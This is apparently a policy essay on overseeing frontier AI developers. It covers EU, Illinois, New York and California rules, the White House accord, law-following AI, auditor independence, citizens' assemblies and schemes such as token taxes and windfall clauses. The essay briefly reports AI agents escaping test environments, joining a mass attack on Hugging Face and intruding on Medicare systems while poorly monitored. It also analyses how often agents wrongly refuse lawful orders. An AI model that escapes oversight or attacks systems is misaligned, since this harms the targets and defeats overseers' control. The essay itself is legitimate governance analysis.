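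Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned managers, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not monitoring its new models properly during tests. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

Self-reporting still had some value. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Outsiders could hardly have made that count without OpenAI's records, and OpenAI could decide whether to share them.

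### The arrangements in December 2026

Governments and companies have set up six main arrangements for checking developers.

| Arrangement | Who checks whom | When it starts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office checks providers of general-purpose models | Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
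| Illinois SB 315 | Private auditors check large developers, and the attorney general enforces the law | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A state office assesses large developers, and the attorney general enforces the law | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Private organisations check developers that volunteer, and the state keeps a register of auditors | 1 January 2027 for SB 813 | None for staying out |
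| White House accord | Auditors hired by six companies report to those companies' boards | Companies are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators check Anthropic and OpenAI at their invitation | No legal date | None |

#### The European Union

The AI Office has the widest powers. It can demand documents from any company that provides a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task). If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a Europe-wide risk, it can test the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the largest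 possible fine for Alphabet would exceed €9 billion.

On paper, the AI Office therefore does well on information and power to act, and the companies do not pay its staff. It is less clear whether it has enough competent people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff in July, 38 of them working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. The duty to report is also weak, since neither article requires the AI Office to publish its test results.

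The AI Office used the first of these powers on 24 August, when it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

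Any case will have to settle whether the AI Act applies to a model still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who says the rules do not apply during a test but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. If that view prevails, the AI Office may be unable to act against a careless test until it has begun to cause damage.

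Much of the system also relies on what companies declare about themselves. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament call for the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about their computing power and test results.

#### The American states

Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits of large AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and give reasons for important changes. From 2028, an auditor will check each year whether the developer follows its framework. According to a guide by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report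 within 30 days. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive them. Illinois therefore has a better reporting requirement than the EU.

It also protects insiders who know about problems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must let staff report concerns anonymously and must give them monthly updates. The OpenAI employees who warned their managers could have used such a process, though the law does not require managers to agree with them.

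Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it, or within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. The rule might have revealed the Medicare intrusion sooner, if it counted as critical, but it would not have required OpenAI to report intrusions it had missed.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Illinois can fine a company at most $1 million for a first violation, which a firm with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about every ten minutes. The EU could fine the same firm $1.5 billion. The Illinois law also doesn't give people harmed by a violation the right to sue.

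New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't require audits or protect whistleblowers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

California has made independent checks on AI available but not mandatory. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems under a voluntary scheme, according to the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote it. AB 1405 adds a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. A careless developer can stay out of the scheme, but the two laws may help create a supply of qualified auditors, which Illinois will need by 2028.

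Congress could still override the states. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that one of the sponsors now wants the bill to set a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Democrats won both chambers in November, which makes this change more likely to last.

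#### The White House accord and invited evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and send the reports to an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or test method.

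The accord may give directors better information, but it fails the other tests or leaves it to the companies to meet them. Each company picks its own auditor, and Görgen notes that no public authority receives the reports. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. The deadlines are not firm either. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House says the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

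In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported that month. Evaluators inside a company could see more, since they can examine models before release and might notice that an agent has left its test environment. But a company that invites evaluators can also choose them, limit what they publish or ask them to leave.

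Nuclear power shows how a law could fix this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at each plant, usually two or more, and the plant's owner cannot send them away. The Commission moves them on after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

### Governments as users of AI

A government can do harm with a model that has passed every audit. Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm with much simpler software. Between 2015 and 2019, the largely automated system claimed welfare debts from more than 400,000 people by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year, as if their earnings never varied. The method was unlawful, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it would need a change in the law. The software worked as officials intended, so an audit of it alone would have found little wrong.

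Some rules now cover how public bodies use AI. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies and certain private firms to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they use it, and to send the results to a regulator. Uuk says this requirement starts on 2 December 2027. California requires a list of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*. Since the White House issued rules in 2025, American federal agencies have had to test "high-impact" AI before using it.

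These rules give the public more information, but agencies do much of the checking themselves. The rules also leave out the uses that matter most to someone planning a coup. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the American rules exclude national security systems. Civilian agencies may therefore face closer scrutiny than the military.

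#### AI that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a safeguard within the government's own systems. AI agents would refuse to break the law even when the person in charge orders them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and indifferent to the law.

Under one proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. A court could then ask whether an agent acted illegally, even if nobody could prove what the official using it intended. Before using agents in sensitive roles, governments would also have to show that the agents follow the law, because a lawsuit after a coup would come too late.

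This partly answers Secretary Hegseth's complaint that "unelected tech executives" should not decide how the armed forces act. A company's terms of use reflect its managers' views, but voters can replace the legislators who write the law.

The hard part is deciding what the law requires. Even judges disagree, as in the two opposite rulings on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. An agent could defer to the government's lawyers, but they may be wrong or under pressure. In 2002, US Justice Department lawyers advised that brutal interrogation methods were legal, and the department later withdrew the advice. An agent that relied on that advice would have helped with the interrogations.

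An agent that trusts its own judgement will make mistakes too. Suppose it judges legality correctly 95% of the time, and an agency gives it 10,000 orders, of which 100 are illegal. It will refuse 95 of the illegal orders, but also 495 of the 9,900 lawful ones. About five in six refusals will be mistaken, and officials will soon learn to ignore the agent's refusals. It would be better for the agent to refuse only when an order is clearly illegal, and to pass doubtful cases to a lawyer or judge who doesn't work for the person giving the order.

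Law-following AI also can't protect people any better than the law does. A government with enough votes could legalise the persecution of a minority and then order its AI agents to carry it out. The proposal is therefore most useful against leaders who would have to break the law to achieve their aims, such as one who has lost an election and wants to stay in office.

### Auditors who depend on the companies

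Regulated companies often gain influence over their regulators, and AI companies are already helping to write their own rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are creating the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, while no regulator would supervise the new body.

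AI companies can argue that they employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models, so rules written without the companies' help would probably be worse. One possible compromise, modeled on FINRA, is for the industry to draft standards that a public body can reject. The public body would need enough experts to judge which ones to reject.

Auditors face similar pressure if the company they check also hires them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80%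 less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

Illinois has adopted only part of this remedy. It bars auditors from having a financial interest in a developer but lets the developer choose its auditor. Random assignment would be a cheap improvement, though it might help less than it did in Gujarat. A second auditor can check a pollution reading by repeating it, but two honest experts may disagree about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate.

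An independent audit can still become a formality. Christoph fears that European enforcement could produce paperwork that meets a legal requirement but reveals little about safety. The Illinois law has a particular weakness because the auditor checks a developer against the developer's own framework, so a developer that promises little can easily comply. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law more favourably, as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. An audit could establish, for instance, that OpenAI monitors its agents as closely as it promised, but not that this monitoring is sufficient.

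Testing the model itself would help answer that second question. The EU has the power to do this, and the California legislature considered something similar. An earlier version of SB 813 included an advanced standard for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### Lost speed and abuse of power

Oversight could also slow careful developers while their rivals carry on. Austin reports that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, said America needs to win the race for "super intelligence" absolutely. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that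 $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what auditing a few large developers would cost.

The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, makes a better point in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, where he argues that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. A single national standard would solve this if it were strong enough. The Illinois audits apply only to large developers and take place once a year, so a company does not have to wait for an auditor's approval before each release. Poor safety also causes delays, as when OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

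The objection is stronger against the power to withdraw a model, because a withdrawal could set a developer back by months. The EU reduces this problem by applying the same rules to every company that offers a general-purpose model in its market, so a careful developer does not have to hold back alone, though a rival that sells only outside the EU would still gain an advantage.

The most troubling objection is that governments can abuse their power over companies. According to Austin, Trump warned AI companies that any attempt at a slowdown could bring the state's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" down on them. The FTC was already investigating several companies that signed his accord, and he later appointed its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to the task force that manages the government's relations with them. A company in that position may hesitate to refuse a White House request, even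 one unrelated to safety.

Legal limits on regulators can reduce this danger. When the European Commission demands access to a model, for example, it must state its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline, and the company can challenge a fine in court. Dividing the work also helps. In Illinois, private auditors look for violations and the attorney general enforces the law. But courts are slow. Anthropic waited almost six months for the California ruling against its designation, and a smaller company might not have survived that long.

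A vindictive government can punish AI companies even without an AI safety law. The Pentagon punished Anthropic under procurement laws, and Trump didn't need a law on AI audits to make his threats. Austin argues that the accord lets the administration approve the cooperation it likes while remaining free to use antitrust law against cooperation that would slow AI down. A statute that set out what developers must do and what officials may demand of them would leave less room for that kind of pressure.

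## Public say in decisions and public share in the gains

Audits and fines can stop an AI company from breaking the rules, but they don't give the public any influence over what it builds or any of the money it makes. Proposals that go further have two separate aims, which are to give people a say in what an institution does and a share of the wealth that AI produces.

The public's share in the gains is easy to withdraw if the public has no say in decisions. Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut because lawmakers have to approve the dividend each year like any other spending. In 2018, Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore the full amount, though the legislature has usually paid less.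 People who depend on the generosity of a company or a foreign government couldn't vote in response to a cut.

The public's say in decisions is often weak when people lack resources. Suppose a citizens' assembly recommends free retraining for everyone whose job AI replaces. The government may agree, but the income tax that would have paid for the courses has disappeared along with the jobs. If the government then breaks its promise, people without savings will struggle to pay for a lawyer or a campaign, and the government has less reason to listen to them because it no longer needs their work.

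### Putting people's will in place of an institution's goal

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general way to give people a say. Deliberative technology means tools that help people exchange views and reach considered judgements, from citizens' assemblies to online platforms. The paper's model divides an institution's decisions into five steps. A town council, for example, would find out what residents want, identify possible actions, predict the effects of each, assess how well those effects match what residents want, and carry out the best action.

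Most powerful institutions already do something similar, but they compare the predicted effects with a goal such as profit. Konya and colleagues would keep this process but replace the goal with the will of the people the institution affects. In simplified form, the institution chooses the action *a* that maximises the sum, over all possible futures *x*, of P(*x* | *a*) × φ(*x*, *w*). P is the probability that the action leads to that future, and φ measures how well the future fits people's will, *w*. An ordinary institution uses its own goal, *G*, in place of *w*.

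They use "will" to mean a preference about the future that a person has thought over and is willing to act on, which excludes whatever someone happens to watch while scrolling. They picture these preferences as a huge table with a row for each person and a column for each statement about the future, such as "Buses run until midnight". Each cell records how much the person supports the statement, from −1 to 1. Nobody can rate every statement, so software has to estimate many of the cells.

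Someone then has to choose how to combine the rows, which Konya and colleagues deliberately leave open. This choice matters as much as the earlier one between adding, multiplying and protecting the worst-off. Even their simple example formula has a weakness, because it counts a statement again each time it is reworded. Suppose average support is 0.6 for "Buses run until midnight" and 0.4 for "Council tax stays the same". A night bus fully matches the first statement (1) and partly conflicts with the second (−0.5), so its score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4. If a campaigner gets the tax statement onto the list in four different wordings, the score falls to −0.2 and the council cancels the bus, although no resident has changed their mind.

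An institution can also ignore the measurement. Konya and colleagues expect resistance from people who would lose power, and accept that changing an institution's goal probably requires support from powerful insiders. Their ideal design, for an imagined colony on Mars, has a stronger safeguard. Citizens would make most important decisions directly, and executives would handle emergencies using constant readings of public will. The executives would have a reason to take those readings seriously because citizens could remove them from office.

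### What assemblies and public consultations have changed

Ireland provides the clearest case of a citizens' assembly affecting a major decision. Between November 2016 and April 2017, 100 people selected to represent the population spent five weekends considering the constitutional amendment that made abortion largely illegal. They heard medical evidence and arguments from all sides, and 64% supported allowing abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks. Parliament had to respond but did not have to agree. It called a referendum, and in May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the amendment.

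Konya and colleagues take the similar percentages as evidence that the assembly was a reasonable guide to informed public opinion. The match was partly luck, since a random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of more than nine percentage points. Still, the assembly gave politicians a reason to act on an issue many had avoided, and the referendum let everyone else accept or reject the result.

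Their other cases are harder to interpret. In 2015, Taiwan used the online platform Polis to consult the public about Uber. Users began in two opposing camps but agreed on several points, which the organiser, Audrey Tang, took into the talks that led to new regulations. In Libya, the United Nations consulted the public through another platform, Remesh, and military leaders agreed a ceasefire a week after the first session. But those leaders were already negotiating, so the timing is weak evidence that the consultation helped. The lead author, Andrew Konya, works at Remesh.

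#### Consultations by AI companies

AI companies have mostly asked the public for advice. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered about 1,000 people to draft principles for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*. Meta held a forum on generative AI with 1,545 participants, according to CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from a Stanford research centre. An earlier Meta forum had a small effect on a product. Meta credits it with a direct role in a feature that automatically mutes some speech in its virtual worlds.

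OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals for changing the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest.

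The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of public approval than it sounds. OpenAI chose the prompts, the participants did not review the Model Spec itself, and nobody asked them whether the final changes reflected their views. The AI model that did the ranking had already learned from data on human preferences, which may have raised the agreement. OpenAI acknowledges these limits and adds that it is less likely to adopt changes to the rules with the highest authority, so the public had less influence over those rules.

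In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents, backed by Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks but became more open to doing so if, for example, the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither account names a product that the companies changed as a result.

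#### Consultations by governments

Governments have also been cautious about letting the public make decisions. About 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy and technology, including AI. The Commission said these would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. In Britain, the medicines regulator MHRA (2026) published the results of public discussions and 760 responses on AI in healthcare, to help a commission draft its recommendations. Critics have accused earlier EU panels of building support for policies the organisers already favoured. An institution could avoid this criticism by promising in advance to adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing.

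*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions, the documents that set out how models should behave. Developers, research organisations, and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit drafts. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three chosen constitutions.

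Such a council might have helped in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Secretary Hegseth objected to limits set by unelected executives, and that objection would not have applied to limits chosen by a representative group of citizens. But the council would need a statute behind it. Otherwise it would depend on the government's willingness to follow its choices, and a government that could change the purchasing rules at will could escape a constitution that barred mass surveillance.

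#### Whether the public knows enough

Polls suggest that Americans want more caution about AI than they are getting. Austin cites polls in which 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that the country could put safeguards in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. But respondents give up nothing by endorsing a pause in a poll, and many may not have considered what they would lose if it happened. Deliberation can test whether people still hold these views after hearing the opposing arguments.

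Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one such test, in October 2025, of proposals from Colorado's AI law. It had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, plus control groups of 273 and 67, which help separate the effect of deliberation from that of the news that month. The Colorado group was small, so its margin of error would be nearly 14 percentage points even if the sample were perfectly random.

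Random invitations don't guarantee a representative group, because people decide whether to accept. Suppose 30% of the population distrusts AI. If 10% of them accept an invitation but only 5% of everyone else does, distrustful people will make up 46% of the group. Organisers can correct for age and sex, but they often don't know how the people who declined felt about AI. Pay, childcare and a few simple questions in the invitation would all help. Elections have a similar problem, since voters differ from non-voters.

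### Paying suppliers for the good they do

People also influence companies through what they buy, but they usually pay for something other than the benefit they want. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that charging per token (a small chunk of text) can reward long-winded answers, while a flat subscription can reward cheap, low-quality ones.

Edelman and colleagues propose AI-enabled "market intermediaries" that would bargain on behalf of large groups of customers. Instead of paying an AI company for subscriptions, 10,000 people might each pay £200 a year to an intermediary, which would pay the company according to how much its assistant improved their lives. The intermediary would judge this by the members' own values, using "thick models of value", which record the reasons behind people's preferences. The company would earn less if its assistant kept a lonely member chatting all night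 than if it helped her make friends.

Pooling customers addresses an imbalance of power. *Teaming Up with AI* warns that if a few companies dominate the market, only customers with enough bargaining power to set their own terms will be able to pay by results. It also warns that judging results is costly and unreliable, and that AI often does the judging. Suppose the intermediary interviews members twice a year at £30 an interview. Interviewing everyone would cost 30% of members' fees, while interviewing a random sample of 400 would cost only 1.2%. In a group of 400, the intermediary would have to interview about half the members to get an equally reliable result, which would cost about 15% of their fees, so the scheme favours large groups.

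The intermediary could randomly choose which new members get the assistant now and which wait six months, to find out whether it caused an improvement. But friendships and careers take longer than that to develop, and a supplier can't wait ten years to be paid.

Manipulation is the harder problem. A supplier could recruit people whose lives were already improving. Its assistant could also change how members judged their own lives, and Anthropic's chatbot study found that users often approve of conversations that could disempower them. The intermediary could check facts such as members' debts or how often they see friends, but such facts leave out much of what people value. A supplier might also bribe the intermediary, which is another agent whose work its principals can't easily see.

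Members could protect themselves if they could leave freely and have an outsider check the assessments. These safeguards would not protect people outside the group. An association of landlords could give a very high score to an assistant that helps landlords evict tenants faster. Edelman and colleagues also suggest higher taxes on businesses that harm people, which could cover harm to outsiders, but a government would then have to decide which businesses count as harmful.

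### AI representatives

Edelman and colleagues also worry that companies will use AI to act faster than citizens can respond. In their example, a powerful company's AI secures permits for an infrastructure project that displaces many people before they can object through democratic means. They propose AI representatives that would negotiate limits on the project immediately. Each would work from a structured record of its constituents' values, such as a moral graph, and would have to give reasons that people could check afterwards.

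Edelman and colleagues consider it inadequate for software to guess what people would approve from their past preferences, because such software isn't accountable to anyone and people change their minds. A record of people's reasons might give better guidance in new situations. But the main test of the moral graph involved 500 Americans and a chatbot's answers, which is very different from negotiating over someone's home. They list as an open question whether the method can work for larger and more varied populations.

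A company with a copy of an AI representative could also have its own AI rehearse the negotiation thousands of times to find the wording that won approval for the least compensation. Keeping the representative secret would make this harder, but would also prevent citizens from inspecting it. Whoever updated the system would have great influence over the result, and keeping it current would mean paying to consult people repeatedly.

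Speed makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose an AI representative makes 1,000 decisions a day and judges its constituents' wishes correctly 99% of the time. It will make about 300 mistakes before a monthly review. Constituents could then dismiss it, but some of those mistakes might be irreversible. It would be safer to let AI representatives object to a project or pause it, but let only people consent to it.

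A government could also keep its own timetable for decisions, however fast companies move. If a permit office must give residents 90 days' notice, they get those 90 days even if an AI system can fill in the application in a minute. Edelman and colleagues argue that countries that rely on human decision-making may lose many of the benefits of AI and find it hard to compete. Delay does have a downside, since AI developers may release several new models in the 18 months or so that Ireland took to get from the assembly's first meeting to the referendum. Assemblies are therefore better suited to lasting questions, such as whether police may use AI to identify protesters, than to the settings of a particular model.

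### Four ways to share the gains

Giving people a share raises different questions, mainly who pays, when payments start and whether the recipients gain any control.

| Scheme | Who pays | When it starts | Control for recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI companies that sign up | When a company's profits become enormous | None, unless the agreement provides it |
| Token tax | Large AI companies, and customers if prices rise | When AI profits or growth become transformative | Voters influence how the government spends it |
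| Public ownership fund | Depends on how the state gets the assets | As soon as the fund earns a return | Voters influence the fund, which may have votes in companies |
| Public computing | Mostly taxpayers | Already under way | Use of the machines |

#### The windfall clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reached a very large share of the world economy. Companies might agree to it because it costs them almost nothing at first and nobody knows which of them, if any, will have to pay.

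Suppose the world economy produces $120 trillion a year, and the clause takes 1% of a company's profits above $120 billion and 20% of any above $1.2 trillion. A company with profits of $200 billion would pay $0.8 billion, while one with profits of $2 trillion would pay about $171 billion. Anthropic, which made a net loss in the first half of 2026, would pay nothing.

The clause works best if one or two companies take most of the gains. If 50 companies each made $100 billion in profit, none would owe anything on the combined $5 trillion, even if AI had put millions of people out of work. A company could also keep its reported profits low by spending heavily on new data centres.

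A company may also be tempted to break a promise it made when doing so cost little, once keeping it becomes expensive. OpenAI made a similar commitment when it capped investors' returns. It dropped the cap in 2025, though its nonprofit got a large stake in the company. A binding contract would be safer than a policy if somebody outside the company had the right to enforce it. Such a contract would commit the company's own profits, unlike the founders' charitable pledges, but recipients would still have no say in how the company made its money.

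#### Token taxes

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for research on token taxes, which would add a surcharge to the price of using a model. With a 10% tax, an AI company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government $0.10. The money would go to the country where the customer used the model, so a company could not avoid the tax by moving its headquarters or data centres. Companies with revenue below a threshold would be exempt.

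Collecting the tax requires a reliable count of tokens. The cloud company that runs the model would first check the count from outside. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use, much as Norway taxes oil at an official price instead of the price a company reports. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's workings. Irwin and colleagues concede that only this last method would work today. Companies that run openly available models on their own machines would be even harder to tax.

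Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. But they would tax only final consumers, because taxing businesses' inputs can distort production and discourage investment. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would be a business customer and pay no token tax, so the tax could still raise money but would not reduce the firm's incentive to replace them.

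They also argue that a token tax would stay stable as models became more efficient, because the same answer would still use the same number of tokens. That would be true of a fixed charge per token, but a tax set as a percentage of the price would raise less as prices fell, unless people bought enough extra tokens to make up for it.

Irwin and colleagues would phase the tax in only once AI profits became transformative, so that it doesn't slow innovation. But they want governments to pass the law early, before states come to depend on AI for revenue and lose their incentive to look after their people. A law passed now could do both by setting the threshold at which the tax would start. A later government could repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly.

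High taxes can also drive away investment, and powerful countries can punish those that impose them. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, since an AI company would find it harder to leave the whole European market than to leave Canada.

#### Public ownership funds

A state could instead own part of the AI industry and use the returns for its people. Alaska and Norway have done something similar with oil money. Alaska pays part of its fund's earnings directly to residents, who can see at once when a politician cuts the payment. Norway pays no individual dividend, but its government can spend roughly the fund's expected yearly return, about 3%, on public services, and parliament decides how.

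Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund but not the dividend. Norway relies more on political agreement that each generation should leave its fund intact for the next. Both funds began with a resource the state already controlled. Governments don't own AI companies, so they would have to buy shares, accept them as tax, or demand them in return for subsidies or contracts.

Each person's share of the gains could be small for a long time. If the US government owned 5% of Anthropic at the offer price, its stake would be worth $75 billion, or about $220 for each American. Spending 3% of that a year would give each person less than $7. A stake bought early could become far more valuable if AI replaced most human work, which is when people would need the money most. But taxpayers would bear the loss if the company failed.

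Ownership doesn't always bring control. When the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. A fund that bought Anthropic's ordinary shares would have votes but could not outvote the founders. Norway's fund votes at thousands of companies' meetings and has sold shares in some on ethical grounds. But people who depend on an industry's profits have a reason to be lenient with it. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions, partly because the rules might have forced the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies.

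#### Public computing

Governments can also share computing power. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, gives researchers access to more than 5,000 advanced chips. The United States has run a pilot programme that lends researchers computing power from government and industry. California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Taxpayers bear most of the cost, and officials or expert panels usually decide who gets time on the machines.

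Public computing power shares the gains less directly than a dividend, but it can strengthen people's say. A university with its own computing power can test a company's claims about a model, and a public health service can develop a tool that no company would find profitable. The public would still have far less computing power than the largest companies. The public supercomputer Isambard-AI uses about 5 megawatts of power, while the Colossus 2 data centre uses about 946. A government that controls access to the machines could also refuse time to its critics, so an independent body should allocate it.

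### People in other countries

Most of these schemes cover only one country. Alaska's dividend goes to Alaskans, and an American fund would probably pay Americans, even though AI may also replace call-centre workers in Manila. According to Mail.ru's *Эксперты ООН видят угрозу в сосредоточении разработок ИИ в нескольких странах*, a United Nations expert panel warned that AI's capabilities and profits are concentrated in a few countries and companies. Many developing countries have effectively no part in the process.

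A token tax would help countries that use AI without producing it, but it would help the countries that spend the most on AI more than the rest. At a rate of 10%, a country where people each spent $200 a year on AI would collect $20 per person, while a country where they each spent $1 would collect ten cents. A windfall clause could send money to the poorest people in any country, since no law requires a company to favour its own country, but those people would depend on whoever chose the recipients.

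Foreigners have even less of a say. OpenAI consulted people in 19 countries, but all of them had to read English, and the forum on AI agents covered only two countries. Companies could include more languages and places at modest cost. Getting governments to act on the results would be harder, because foreigners can't vote out a government that ignores their assembly. People abroad therefore depend mostly on their own governments, which can set conditions for selling AI in their markets. A small country has much more bargaining power if its neighbours set the same conditions.
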